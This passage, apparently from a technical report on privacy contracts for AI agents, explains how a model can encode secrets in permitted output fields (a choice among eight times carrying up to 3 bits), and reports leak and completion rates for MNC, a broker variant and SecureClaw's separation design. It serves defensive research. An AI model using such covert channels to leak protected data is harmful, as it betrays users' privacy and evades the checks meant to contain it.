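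A contract does not prevent a model from encoding secrets in the permitted fields. For example, if a model chooses which of eight free times to offer, its choice can carry up to 3 bits about why the other times are taken. Contracts also do not apply outside the system, so a supplier who receives the assistant's email can forward it to anyone. Zhang acknowledges the same limit for Agent libOS.

Some tasks can't be completed with a harmless message because they need evidence drawn from the secret. In 400 such cases, MNC exposed forbidden information in 4.2% and completed 68% of the tasks. Another version limits the total risk and can pass difficult cases to a trusted broker, which does the private computation and returns only the permitted result. It exposed information in 1.6% of cases and completed 80% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies a similar separation to the whole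 agent by keeping raw protected data outside the part where the model runs, so the model can't hide that data in the text it writes.
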